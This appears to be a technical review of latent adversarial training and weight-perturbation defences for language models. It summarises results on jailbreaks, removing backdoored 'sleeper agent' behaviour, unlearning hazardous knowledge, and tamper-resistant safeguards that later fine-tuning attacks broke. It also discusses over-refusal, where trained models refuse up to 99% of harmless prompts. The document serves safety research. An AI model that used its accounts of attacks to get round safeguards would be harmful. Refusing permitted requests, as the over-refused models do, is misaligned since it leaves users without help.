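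They planted backdoors in several models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data with LAT, with perturbations at the input, or with random noise in the activations. For text models, perturbing the input meant perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the first layer. LAT gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and resistance to unfamiliar attacks on ImageNet, but its advantage was small on a text classification task.

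Results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat in two experiments that used different fine-tuning data. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding perturbations did in one experiment and worse in the other. In some runs, all three kinds of perturbation made a backdoor stronger.

LAT can also create a new weakness. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer internal directions, which made refusal easier to disable for someone with access to the model's activations.

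### Targeted latent adversarial training

An untargeted search can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, which teaches it little about harmful requests. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the search a specific harmful answer to aim for. Each training example has a harmful request, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The search looks for the δ that minimises

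attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

and training then updates the weights to lower

defence loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

with the same δ in place. Both losses have one term that pulls towards an answer and one that pushes away from the other.

Suppose each answer is a single word and the search can choose between two perturbations. Perturbation A makes the model likely to give the harmful answer, and perturbation B makes it produce mostly nonsense.

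| Perturbation | P(c) | P(r) | Untargeted loss, −log P(c) | Attack loss | Defence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 6.21 | 0.13 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 4.66 | 3.01 |

A targeted search selects A because it minimises the attack loss, so training addresses the failure that matters, whereas an untargeted search selects B because it maximises the untargeted loss.

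Sheshadri and colleagues got their best results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own norm limit, and settled on four evenly spaced layers. For their jailbreak experiments, they chose layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of the models' 32 layers, although Jermyn had advised against perturbing the last few. This is less of a problem because they perturbed only the prompt positions. A perturbation there can affect the answer only through later attention layers, except for the answer's first word, which the model predicts from the last prompt position.

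*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) gives a full configuration. One training step runs as follows.

1. Add perturbations at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.
2. Take 16 gradient steps that move the perturbations towards the wrong answer, while keeping their norm at 6 or less.
3. Update the weights four times on the same batch, towards the right answer.
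4. Remove the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

Using the perturbation from one search for all four updates saves computation. But the search found that perturbation for the weights before the first update, so by the fourth it may no longer be close to the worst one.

### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct after ordinary refusal training and after refusal training with perturbations at the embedding layer and the four deeper layers. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by two measures of ordinary behaviour. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

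| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests reworded by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of the answer supplied by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Text optimised with gradients | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance plus optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
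| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

In every row where some attacks still succeeded after refusal training, the perturbations cut those successes by half or more. They also lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.6 points. The last column adds perturbations to both the embeddings and deeper layers, so it doesn't show how much the deeper layers contributed. Automatic grading adds some uncertainty too, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from reading the outputs that, in some cases, most answers graded as successful attacks were false positives.

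With an untargeted search, the model did about as well as with a targeted one, or slightly worse, against most attacks, but much worse against optimised text and supplied answer openings. The untargeted search did less harm to the model's general ability.

The method also takes much less compute than adversarial training on text. On Llama-2-7B-chat, it matched or beat a method that searches for adversarial prompts on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Neither model is completely secure. In manual tests of the Llama 3 model, a request framed as a question about history still bypassed the model's safeguards.

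Later tests with harder prompts found that targeted LAT can make models refuse many more harmless requests, a serious side effect, although the last row of the table makes the side effects look negligible. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that targeted LAT almost quadrupled the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, in all three models they tested. Merzouk and colleagues used a subset of especially difficult prompts from the same benchmark and found that targeted LAT raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 53% to 99%.

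A model that refuses 99% of these prompts can't be telling harmful requests apart from harmless ones that sound similar. Some of its resistance to jailbreaks must come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous. The usual ability tests don't detect this, because their questions rarely sound dangerous.

Merzouk and colleagues avoided most of this effect by changing the training data. They trained the model to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while the search pushed it to agree. Although the training included no harmful requests, almost no jailbreaks succeeded afterwards, and the model refused 66% of the harmless prompts. They stopped after 30 steps because the model's ability began to decline. So perturbing activations doesn't have to cause heavy over-refusal, though it is unclear why disagreeing with such statements should protect against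 jailbreaks.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Backdoors fit the original motive for LAT most closely, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in training. Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models that other researchers had trained to help with harmful requests when a secret keyword appears in the prompt.

They fine-tuned each model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two responses to the same prompt. With LAT, the search perturbed the activations at four layers until the model preferred the harmful response, and training then made it prefer the harmless one. For four of the five models, the table shows the average safety score that a reward model gave to responses when the prompt contained the trigger. Higher scores mean safer responses.

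| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| 2 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| 3 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

DPO alone made the fifth model's backdoor stronger. When training included another team's guesses at the trigger, that model scored −12.74 with DPO alone and 2.43 with LAT. LAT usually reduced MMLU accuracy by less than one point compared with DPO alone, but reduced it by 2.3 points in one model.

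Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a model's hidden harmful behaviour survives safety training. Their results are the strongest evidence for LAT on any task, but they don't support such a broad conclusion. All five triggers were keywords, and the training data contained the general kind of harmful response that the backdoors produced. A developer who doesn't know what kind of behaviour is hidden can't give the search for perturbations a target.

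### Making a model forget

Unlearning trains a model to lose specific knowledge. The search perturbs the model's activations to bring that knowledge back, and training suppresses the knowledge despite the perturbation.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books, then tried to recover the knowledge by asking in Spanish or by putting a summary of the series in the prompt. With the summary, a familiarity score was 0.575 for the original model, 0.116 after ordinary unlearning, and 0.039 after unlearning with latent adversarial training (LAT). MMLU accuracy was 1.7 points lower with LAT.

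A second experiment targeted potentially dangerous knowledge of biology. The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 62.5% of the test questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on the same two examples up to 20 times.

| Unlearning method | After fine-tuning on two examples |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% |
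| Representation misdirection | 50.3% |
| Representation misdirection with LAT | 43.0% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text, and representation misdirection pushes its activations on that text towards a random vector. Adding LAT to gradient ascent lowered the score from 37.4% to 26.9%, close to guessing, before the extra fine-tuning. Yet fine-tuning on two examples restored most of the knowledge. Averaged over both methods and over biology and cybersecurity questions, it closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model when LAT was used, compared with 74.7% when it was not. This suggests that the training mainly suppressed the knowledge. Resisting an attacker who can change the weights probably requires training directly against weight changes.

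### Searching for many kinds of failure

Targeted LAT always steers towards one prepared answer, so the failures it trains on resemble one another. Chen and colleagues argue that this is why it did little against requests disguised as computer code. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the harmfulness score for that attack only from 23.3 to 19.9 on a 0-to-100 scale.

The target-free method searches for 64 perturbations at once, without using any examples of harmful answers. It adds each perturbation at layer 10 and measures the resulting shift in the activations at layer 20, averaged over eight harmful prompts. The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix, and the search maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This sum is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they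 are parallel and 2 if they are perpendicular.

The original model refuses harmful prompts, so a large change in its later activations often means that it stops refusing, even though this objective doesn't refer to harm. In one search, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% to about 70% within a few steps. Different perturbations produced different kinds of answer, including role play, code and other languages. Training then teaches the model to refuse under all these perturbations.

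The table compares three models. The harmfulness score is the average over seven attacks, and over-refusal is the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts the model refuses.

| Model | Harmfulness, original | Harmfulness, targeted LAT | Harmfulness, target-free LAT | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, targeted LAT | Over-refusal, target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
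| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

The harmfulness score for requests disguised as code fell to 6.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, and the other two models improved similarly. Models trained with the target-free method also refused fewer harmless prompts than those trained with targeted LAT, though the difference was small on Mistral. Training on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts, separate from the test prompts, probably helped reduce these refusals.

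Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity causes the improvement. In their main test, the 64 most dissimilar of 512 perturbations protected the model as well as all 512, and both sets did better than a single targeted perturbation. This shows that using more than 64 perturbations adds little, but the test doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the changed objective, because they didn't train on 64 similar perturbations.

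### Can a real prompt produce the perturbed activations?

As with input perturbations, the gradient is valid for the loss under the perturbation. Lowering that loss helps users only if what the model learns at the perturbed activations carries over to the activations real prompts produce.

A search for worst-case perturbations can reach activations that no input produces and miss some that real inputs do produce. Suppose a toy network's first layer turns an input x between −1 and 1 into the pair of activations (x, x²), so every pair it can produce lies on a curve. The input 0 gives (0, 0), and a search with radius 0.5 might move this to (0, −0.5), which no input can produce because x² is never negative. The same search can't reach (1, 1), which the input 1 produces. Raising the radius to 1.5 brings (1, 1) within range, along with many more impossible pairs.

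A norm limit can therefore fail by including activations that never occur, so that the model loses useful behaviour in learning to handle them, or by excluding activations that real jailbreaks cause. Casper and colleagues note that layers typically can't produce every possible set of activations, and they regard this as part of LAT's appeal. A search that can go beyond the activations real prompts produce may expose failures whose triggers the developers haven't found. If the model behaves well everywhere within the limit, it also behaves well on every real prompt whose activations fall inside it. Training on the unrealistic activations then reduces ability or causes over-refusal, but it doesn't undermine the protection.

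A norm limit also has the same scale problem as a fixed radius for weights, because some activations normally vary far more than others. Typical activation size differs between models too. Chen and colleagues used perturbations of length 15 for Qwen2.5-7B but 1.5 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

One remedy is to measure each change relative to an activation's normal variation, much as ASAM measures shifts relative to the weights. Casper and colleagues tried this and saw no clear difference. In the Harry Potter experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried a more thorough version, rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally. LAT then barely improved on ordinary unlearning, lowering the familiarity score from 0.130 to 0.119 when the prompt included the summary. Under the plain norm limit, LAT had lowered it from 0.116 to 0.039. With the rescaling, MMLU accuracy no longer fell.

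Much of LAT's effect in that experiment may have come from perturbations in directions where activations rarely vary. But Sheshadri and colleagues also switched to training a small set of added weights in this version, and the new limit may have been too tight. A more direct test would be to compare the perturbed activations with those that successful jailbreaks produce.

### Limiting the damage

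The other safeguards limit how much the model changes on ordinary prompts, rather than making the perturbations more realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues add one of two terms to the defence loss, each computed without perturbation.

The simpler term is the ordinary loss on a set of harmless conversations. The alternative penalises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's on the same conversations. Suppose the original model would begin a reply with one of three good words, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the recorded reply begins with the second. The ordinary loss pushes that word's probability towards 1, while the KL penalty is zero if the new model keeps all three probabilities the same. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL penalty generally worked better, particularly for more capable models, whose own answers may be better than the recorded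 ones.

Either term protects only the kinds of prompts in the harmless data. Ordinary conversations rarely include questions that sound dangerous but aren't, which may be why LAT can leave MMLU accuracy nearly unchanged and still cause heavy over-refusal.

Sheshadri and colleagues' use of perturbations could add to over-refusal. In their jailbreak training, they perturb activations only when the right response is a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse whenever its activations look unusual. Chen and colleagues also perturb activations on harmless prompts and penalise any drift from the original model's answers, which removes this shortcut. Their models over-refuse less, which fits this explanation, but their method differs in too many other ways to confirm it.

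The size of the perturbation still matters with these safeguards in place. Chen and colleagues varied it on Qwen2.5-7B, with a KL penalty throughout.

| Length of the perturbation | Effect on the search | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 up to 15 | Finds more harmful and more varied answers | Resistance to jailbreaks improves sharply |
| Above 15 | Answers become more varied but less harmful | Resistance gets slightly worse, over-refusal rises clearly and helpfulness falls |

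Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to perturbations that push activations outside their normal range. This matches the reachability concern, and it means that beyond some size, a stronger perturbation worsens both ability and safety instead of trading one for the other. The best size also depends on the layer. In the experiments with representation misdirection, Sheshadri and colleagues had to limit perturbations to a smaller size at an earlier layer, or the model failed to unlearn.

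### Replacing the norm limit

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, object that a norm ball relies on a possibly false assumption about the geometry of activations. Their adversarial method has no norm limit and instead penalises the search when it changes the model's behaviour on harmless instructions.

The method, adversarial LIRA, divides the network into three parts. In the attack phase, it trains the first third of the layers so that harmful instructions again produce the harmful answers that earlier training had blocked. The loss for this phase is

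KL on harmful answers + KL on harmless instructions

where each KL divergence compares the current model with the original. In the next phase, it trains the middle third to treat a harmful instruction like a similar harmless one, or like one that the model already refuses. The two phases then repeat.

The penalty now depends on how much a change disrupts the model's ordinary behaviour, regardless of the change's size. The middle layers also receive activations that a working network has computed from a real instruction. This makes nonsense less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the original early layers could have produced the same activations for any prompt. The penalty also depends on which harmless instructions the developers include.

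Easley and Farquhar report results for Gemma 2 9B. Circuit breakers, an earlier defence, train a model so that its activations on harmful requests no longer resemble those it produced before the training.

| Method | Attacks on embeddings that succeeded | Attacks with optimised text that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% | 2.3% |
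| LIRA without the attack phase | 75.0% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial LIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The first column shows results on an unusually hard test, because the attacker can set the prompt's embeddings to any values, including ones that match no real words. The attack phase mattered even more for a backdoor that made the model write insecure code. LIRA alone lowered the rate of such code by 4.9%, while adversarial LIRA lowered it by 73.0%.

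These results are strong, but they don't show that the penalty works better than a norm limit, because Easley and Farquhar didn't compare LIRA with LAT. The two methods also differ in which layers they train and which gradients they use. Easley and Farquhar didn't report refusals on OR-Bench either, where LAT's main side effect appeared.

### A cheaper search

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight steps of searching for a perturbation take about two thirds of LAT's computation. To reduce this, they run the search on a copy of the model without the 25% of feed-forward neurons that matter least to the loss, then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. They also freeze the original weights and train only a small correction to the activations at one layer.

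Together these changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, but also reduced robustness. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B as a classifier of film reviews, attacks with optimised text succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 2% with full LAT and 15% with the modified version that includes these changes. Accuracy on clean reviews was 95% with full LAT and 98% with the modified version.

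The shortcut works only while the smaller copy fails in the same ways as the full model. In tests on a smaller model, removing 25% of the neurons raised the attack success rate from 26% to 33%, but removing half raised it to 89%, by which point the perturbations no longer exposed the full model's weaknesses. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it isn't yet clear how well the shortcut would work for a model that writes free text.

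## Can worst-case weight changes make safety training survive later fine-tuning?

Safety training that withstands unusual prompts can still disappear when someone trains the model further. Models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to forget dangerous knowledge regained much of it after fine-tuning on two examples. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and some companies fine-tune closed models on data that customers upload. Developers have therefore tried simulating harmful weight changes during safety training. This slows the kinds of fine-tuning they simulate, but other researchers have broken the best-known defence with small changes to the attack. That defence also makes the model lose much of its ordinary ability.

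### A much larger neighbourhood

Fine-tuning can move the weights much further than SAM does. With AdamW and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the first step changes almost every weight by about that amount. In a model with 7 billion weights, that is a total distance of about 1.7, roughly 170 times the radius in the SAM experiments below. An attack may take hundreds of steps. The neighbourhood also changes from a ball to the set of points that some combination of data, optimizer and number of steps can reach.

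At that distance, we can no longer rely on the relative gradient error to show that the perturbed gradient helps the unperturbed model. The methods below therefore use two gradients. The perturbed gradient only has to improve the model's behaviour after the simulated change, while a separate gradient, computed at the original weights, protects the model's ordinary abilities.

### SAM for unlearning

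*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia et al., 2025) uses the smallest simulated change. Its forget loss is low when the model does badly on the text it should forget, and its retain loss is the ordinary loss on other text. One training step runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g of the forget loss at w, and set ε = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient of the forget loss at w + ε.
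3. Compute the gradient of the retain loss at w.
4. Add the two gradients from steps 2 and 3, with a weight on the second, and apply the sum to w.

The shift ε raises the forget loss, so it approximates the small weight change that best restores the knowledge. As in ordinary SAM, the update treats ε as constant, even though ε depends on w.

The main forget loss was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy on questions about potentially dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The random-noise version averages over three random shifts per step.

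| Fine-tuning after unlearning | NPO | NPO with random noise | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 58% | 41% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 59% | 55% |

SAM helped most when the attacker had few examples, and its advantage over random noise grew when the attacker trained on them for longer. With 60 examples, the attacker recovered most of the knowledge despite SAM. NPO alone had already reduced accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, to 44%, and adding SAM lowered it only a little more, to 42%. Representation misdirection kept MMLU accuracy at 57%, but adding SAM to it hardly helped. After fine-tuning on 20 examples, biology accuracy was 58% with SAM and 61% without.

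Fan and colleagues used a radius of ρ = 0.01. When they made the model forget the Harry Potter books, raising ρ to 0.1 reduced its score for recovering verbatim text after fine-tuning from 58.4 to 53.0 (the original model scored 99.6). But its score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 35.5 to 23.9. At every radius, the model had forgotten the books completely before fine-tuning, so the larger radius mainly damaged the knowledge it should have kept. These results don't support Fan and colleagues' claim that a large radius prevents effective forgetting. *SAUL* (2026) also computes the retain loss under a worst-case shift, with a separate radius, which should make the knowledge the model is meant to keep less fragile.

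### Booster

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, consider a company that fine-tunes its model on customers' data, some of it harmful. Before offering the model to customers, the company trains it to minimise

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α gₕ/‖gₕ‖)]

where f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on harmful answers and gₕ is the gradient of h at w. The bracket measures how much one simulated step of harmful training, of length α, would lower the harmful loss.

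The update needs three gradients, and Booster applies their combination to w:

w ← w − η [∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w − α gₕ/‖gₕ‖))]

This method also ignores how the simulated step depends on w. This matters little for a short step, because the dropped term shrinks with α², faster than the difference between the two harmful gradients, which shrinks with α.

As a side effect, the penalty can push the weights towards the point where the harmful loss is lowest. Suppose the harmful loss is ½w² and w is 2. A simulated step of 0.1 moves w to 1.9, where the gradient is 1.9 instead of 2. The original gradient minus the new one is positive, so the penalty pushes w down towards 0, where the harmful loss is lowest. This happens because the penalty favours weights where the harmful loss is flat, and the loss is flat at its minimum. Only the refusal loss f counteracts this push.

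Huang and colleagues found that a model trained with Booster started fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than a model with ordinary safety training, but its harmful loss then fell more slowly. Raising λ from 5 to 100 increased the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning from about 8% to 77%. They suggest that a large λ keeps the model from learning to refuse.

With the default settings, Booster worked well against small amounts of harmful data. The table shows the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful.

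| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary safety training | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

Accuracy on the customer's task did not drop, but the main experiments include no broader test of ability. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

When the length of the simulated step, α, was 0.01, the share of harmful answers was 4.7%. It was 8.3% with the default of 0.1, but 72.4% with 0.5, far worse than with no defence. Evidently, a one-step simulation can't cover a long fine-tuning run just by taking a bigger step. These lengths aren't comparable with Fan and colleagues' ρ, because Huang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

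### Tampering attack resistance

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulate the fine-tuning run itself. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), first pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. It then repeats the following step, 750 times in the main experiments.

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, using one of several simulated attacks.
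2. At points along the way, compute the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss at the copy's current weights, and average these gradients.
3. Compute the gradient of a retain loss at the original weights. This loss penalises poor predictions and changed activations on harmless text.
4. Discard the copy and apply a weighted sum of the two gradients to the original weights.

TAR has no explicit radius. The number of steps and the attacker's learning rate determine how far the weights move.

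For their tamper-resistance loss, Tamirisa and colleagues maximise entropy, which rewards the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible words. This worked better than reversing the sign of the attacker's loss. With the sign reversed, the attacker's loss shot up for the first few steps but was low again later in the run.

The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks in each area, most of them 500 steps long.

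| Area | Hazardous knowledge, no defence | After attacks, representation misdirection | After attacks, TAR | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR kept accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it lowered general-knowledge accuracy by 7.5 to 12.6 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the original model. Before any fine-tuning, TAR had raised their success rate from 14.7% to 31.4%.

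### What the shortcut leaves out

| | SAM for unlearning | Booster | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated change | One step that raises the forget loss | One step that lowers the harmful loss | 64 steps of fine-tuning |
| What sets its size | ρ = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | Learning rate and number of steps |
| Gradient at the changed weights | Forget loss | Harmful loss | Entropy on hazardous text |
| Gradient at the original weights | Retain loss | Refusal and harmful losses | Retain loss |

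All three methods apply the gradient to the original weights as if the simulated change were a fixed shift, but the change depends on the weights where the attack starts. Suppose each step of the attack removes 5% of the remaining distance to a harmful minimum. Moving the starting weight by 1 then moves the endpoint by 0.95 after one step, but only 0.04 after 64 steps. TAR's update is calculated as if the endpoint moved by 1. If the loss instead curves downwards and each step increases the distance from a crest by 5%, the endpoint moves by about 23 after 64 steps.

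On a simple bowl-shaped loss, these factors are all positive, so TAR's gradient would have the wrong length in each direction, but following it would still lower the loss after the attack. On a real loss surface, the curvature changes along the path, and over 64 steps the gradient can also end up pointing in a wrong direction. Danskin's theorem doesn't justify the shortcut, because it requires the attacker to find the maximum of the same loss that the developer is minimising, whereas TAR's simulated attacker improves its predictions and the developer maximises entropy.

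Tamirisa and colleagues' training curves show that the shortcut can still work. As training progressed, entropy rose along the entire simulated run, so the approximate gradient improved the model's behaviour 64 steps away. In a test of simulations with 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer simulations also gave longer protection.

### Tests by other researchers

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, shuffling the training data differently each time. The best run of each attack raised biology accuracy above 60%, although the first version of the TAR paper had reported that two of the three failed completely. Different training software and slightly different settings also changed the results a great deal.

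They also objected to averaging results across the attacks, because an attacker needs only one that works. Most of the original 28 attacks were variations on one approach. The most effective kind, which trains only a small set of added weights, made up 2 of the 28, so it barely affected the average.

TAR's protection seemed to depend on an accidental instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, when enormous gradients threw the weights off course. When Qi and colleagues kept those steps stable, the attack consistently recovered most of the knowledge. Fine-tuning on the text that TAR was supposed to preserve also recovered much of it, so TAR had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

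The model lost more ability than its general knowledge scores indicate. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. It also often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which is the source of the TAR results above. They confirmed that robustness varies at 1,000 steps and traced the earlier, more consistent results to a bug that made the test attacks reuse data orders from training. They found that protection usually held for 500 steps across different orders, and they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, down from up to 5,000 in the first version. Huang and colleagues accept that unforeseen attacks may break defences of this kind, but argue that research on such defences should continue.

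Later results are no more encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama-3-8B with TAR and with LAT, against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each attack on each model. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering a general ability score by no more than 10%. The experiment measured refusals, where TAR was weakest from the start, so it doesn't show how long TAR can suppress knowledge. *TamperBench* also cites a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while the best defences last only several hundred in other people's tests.

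A few hundred steps is a low barrier for a determined attacker. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fairly small model cost about $200. TAR's training simulates 48,000 steps. Larger models would cost more to attack, but the post reports no known rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

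### Typical and worst directions

Testing language models with random weight changes greatly overstates how well they withstand fine-tuning. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how a model's abilities change as its weights move in a straight line. In a random direction, the model performs almost as well as before up to a certain distance, then quickly loses all its abilities, so the region around its weights resembles a basin with steep walls. In the worst direction, performance drops sharply close to the starting point. Fine-tuning directions fall between these extremes.

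The paper also bounds how much ability fine-tuning can remove. The bound depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and on σ, the amount of random noise per weight that the model tolerates. Such a bound is weak once the distance exceeds a few σ. In a model with 7 billion weights, random noise of size σ per weight has a total length of about 84,000σ, so a basin can be tens of thousands of times wider in random directions than the distance over which the bound gives useful protection.

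The steep walls appear mainly when the test marks generated answers as right or wrong, whereas the probabilities the model gives to answers change smoothly. A safety test that only counts harmful answers could therefore show no change until the model is close to failing. This is a reason to track the loss on harmful answers as well.

It isn't clear that flatness is the right target. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared SAM-trained image classifiers with "grokked" ones, which had kept training long after fitting their data until they suddenly began to generalize. It found that flatness alone didn't explain why the grokked models were better at unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes existing defences, including SAM, as largely empirical, and says researchers still don't understand well why models relearn so easily.

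### How far the protection reaches

Models trained with TAR against simulated 64-step attacks resisted many 500-step attacks, including some that used text absent from training. This is the strongest evidence that a perturbed gradient stays useful even when the perturbation is large. If TAR worked only against the attacks simulated in training, the models should have failed sooner.

But the protection worked only on some fine-tuning paths. In Qi and colleagues' tests, attacks that started from the same weights and used the same data sometimes failed, but when the early steps were stable, the loss on hazardous text fell smoothly to zero. The simulated attacks had therefore not made the loss high everywhere that fine-tuning can reach. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that protection depended on which attacks they simulated. An attack that mixed harmless and hazardous text recovered an average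 accuracy of 58.7%, which dropped to 29.7% after they added a 64-step version of it to the simulations. This large improvement against a known attack suggests that TAR's gradient carries over to longer attacks much better than to different ones.
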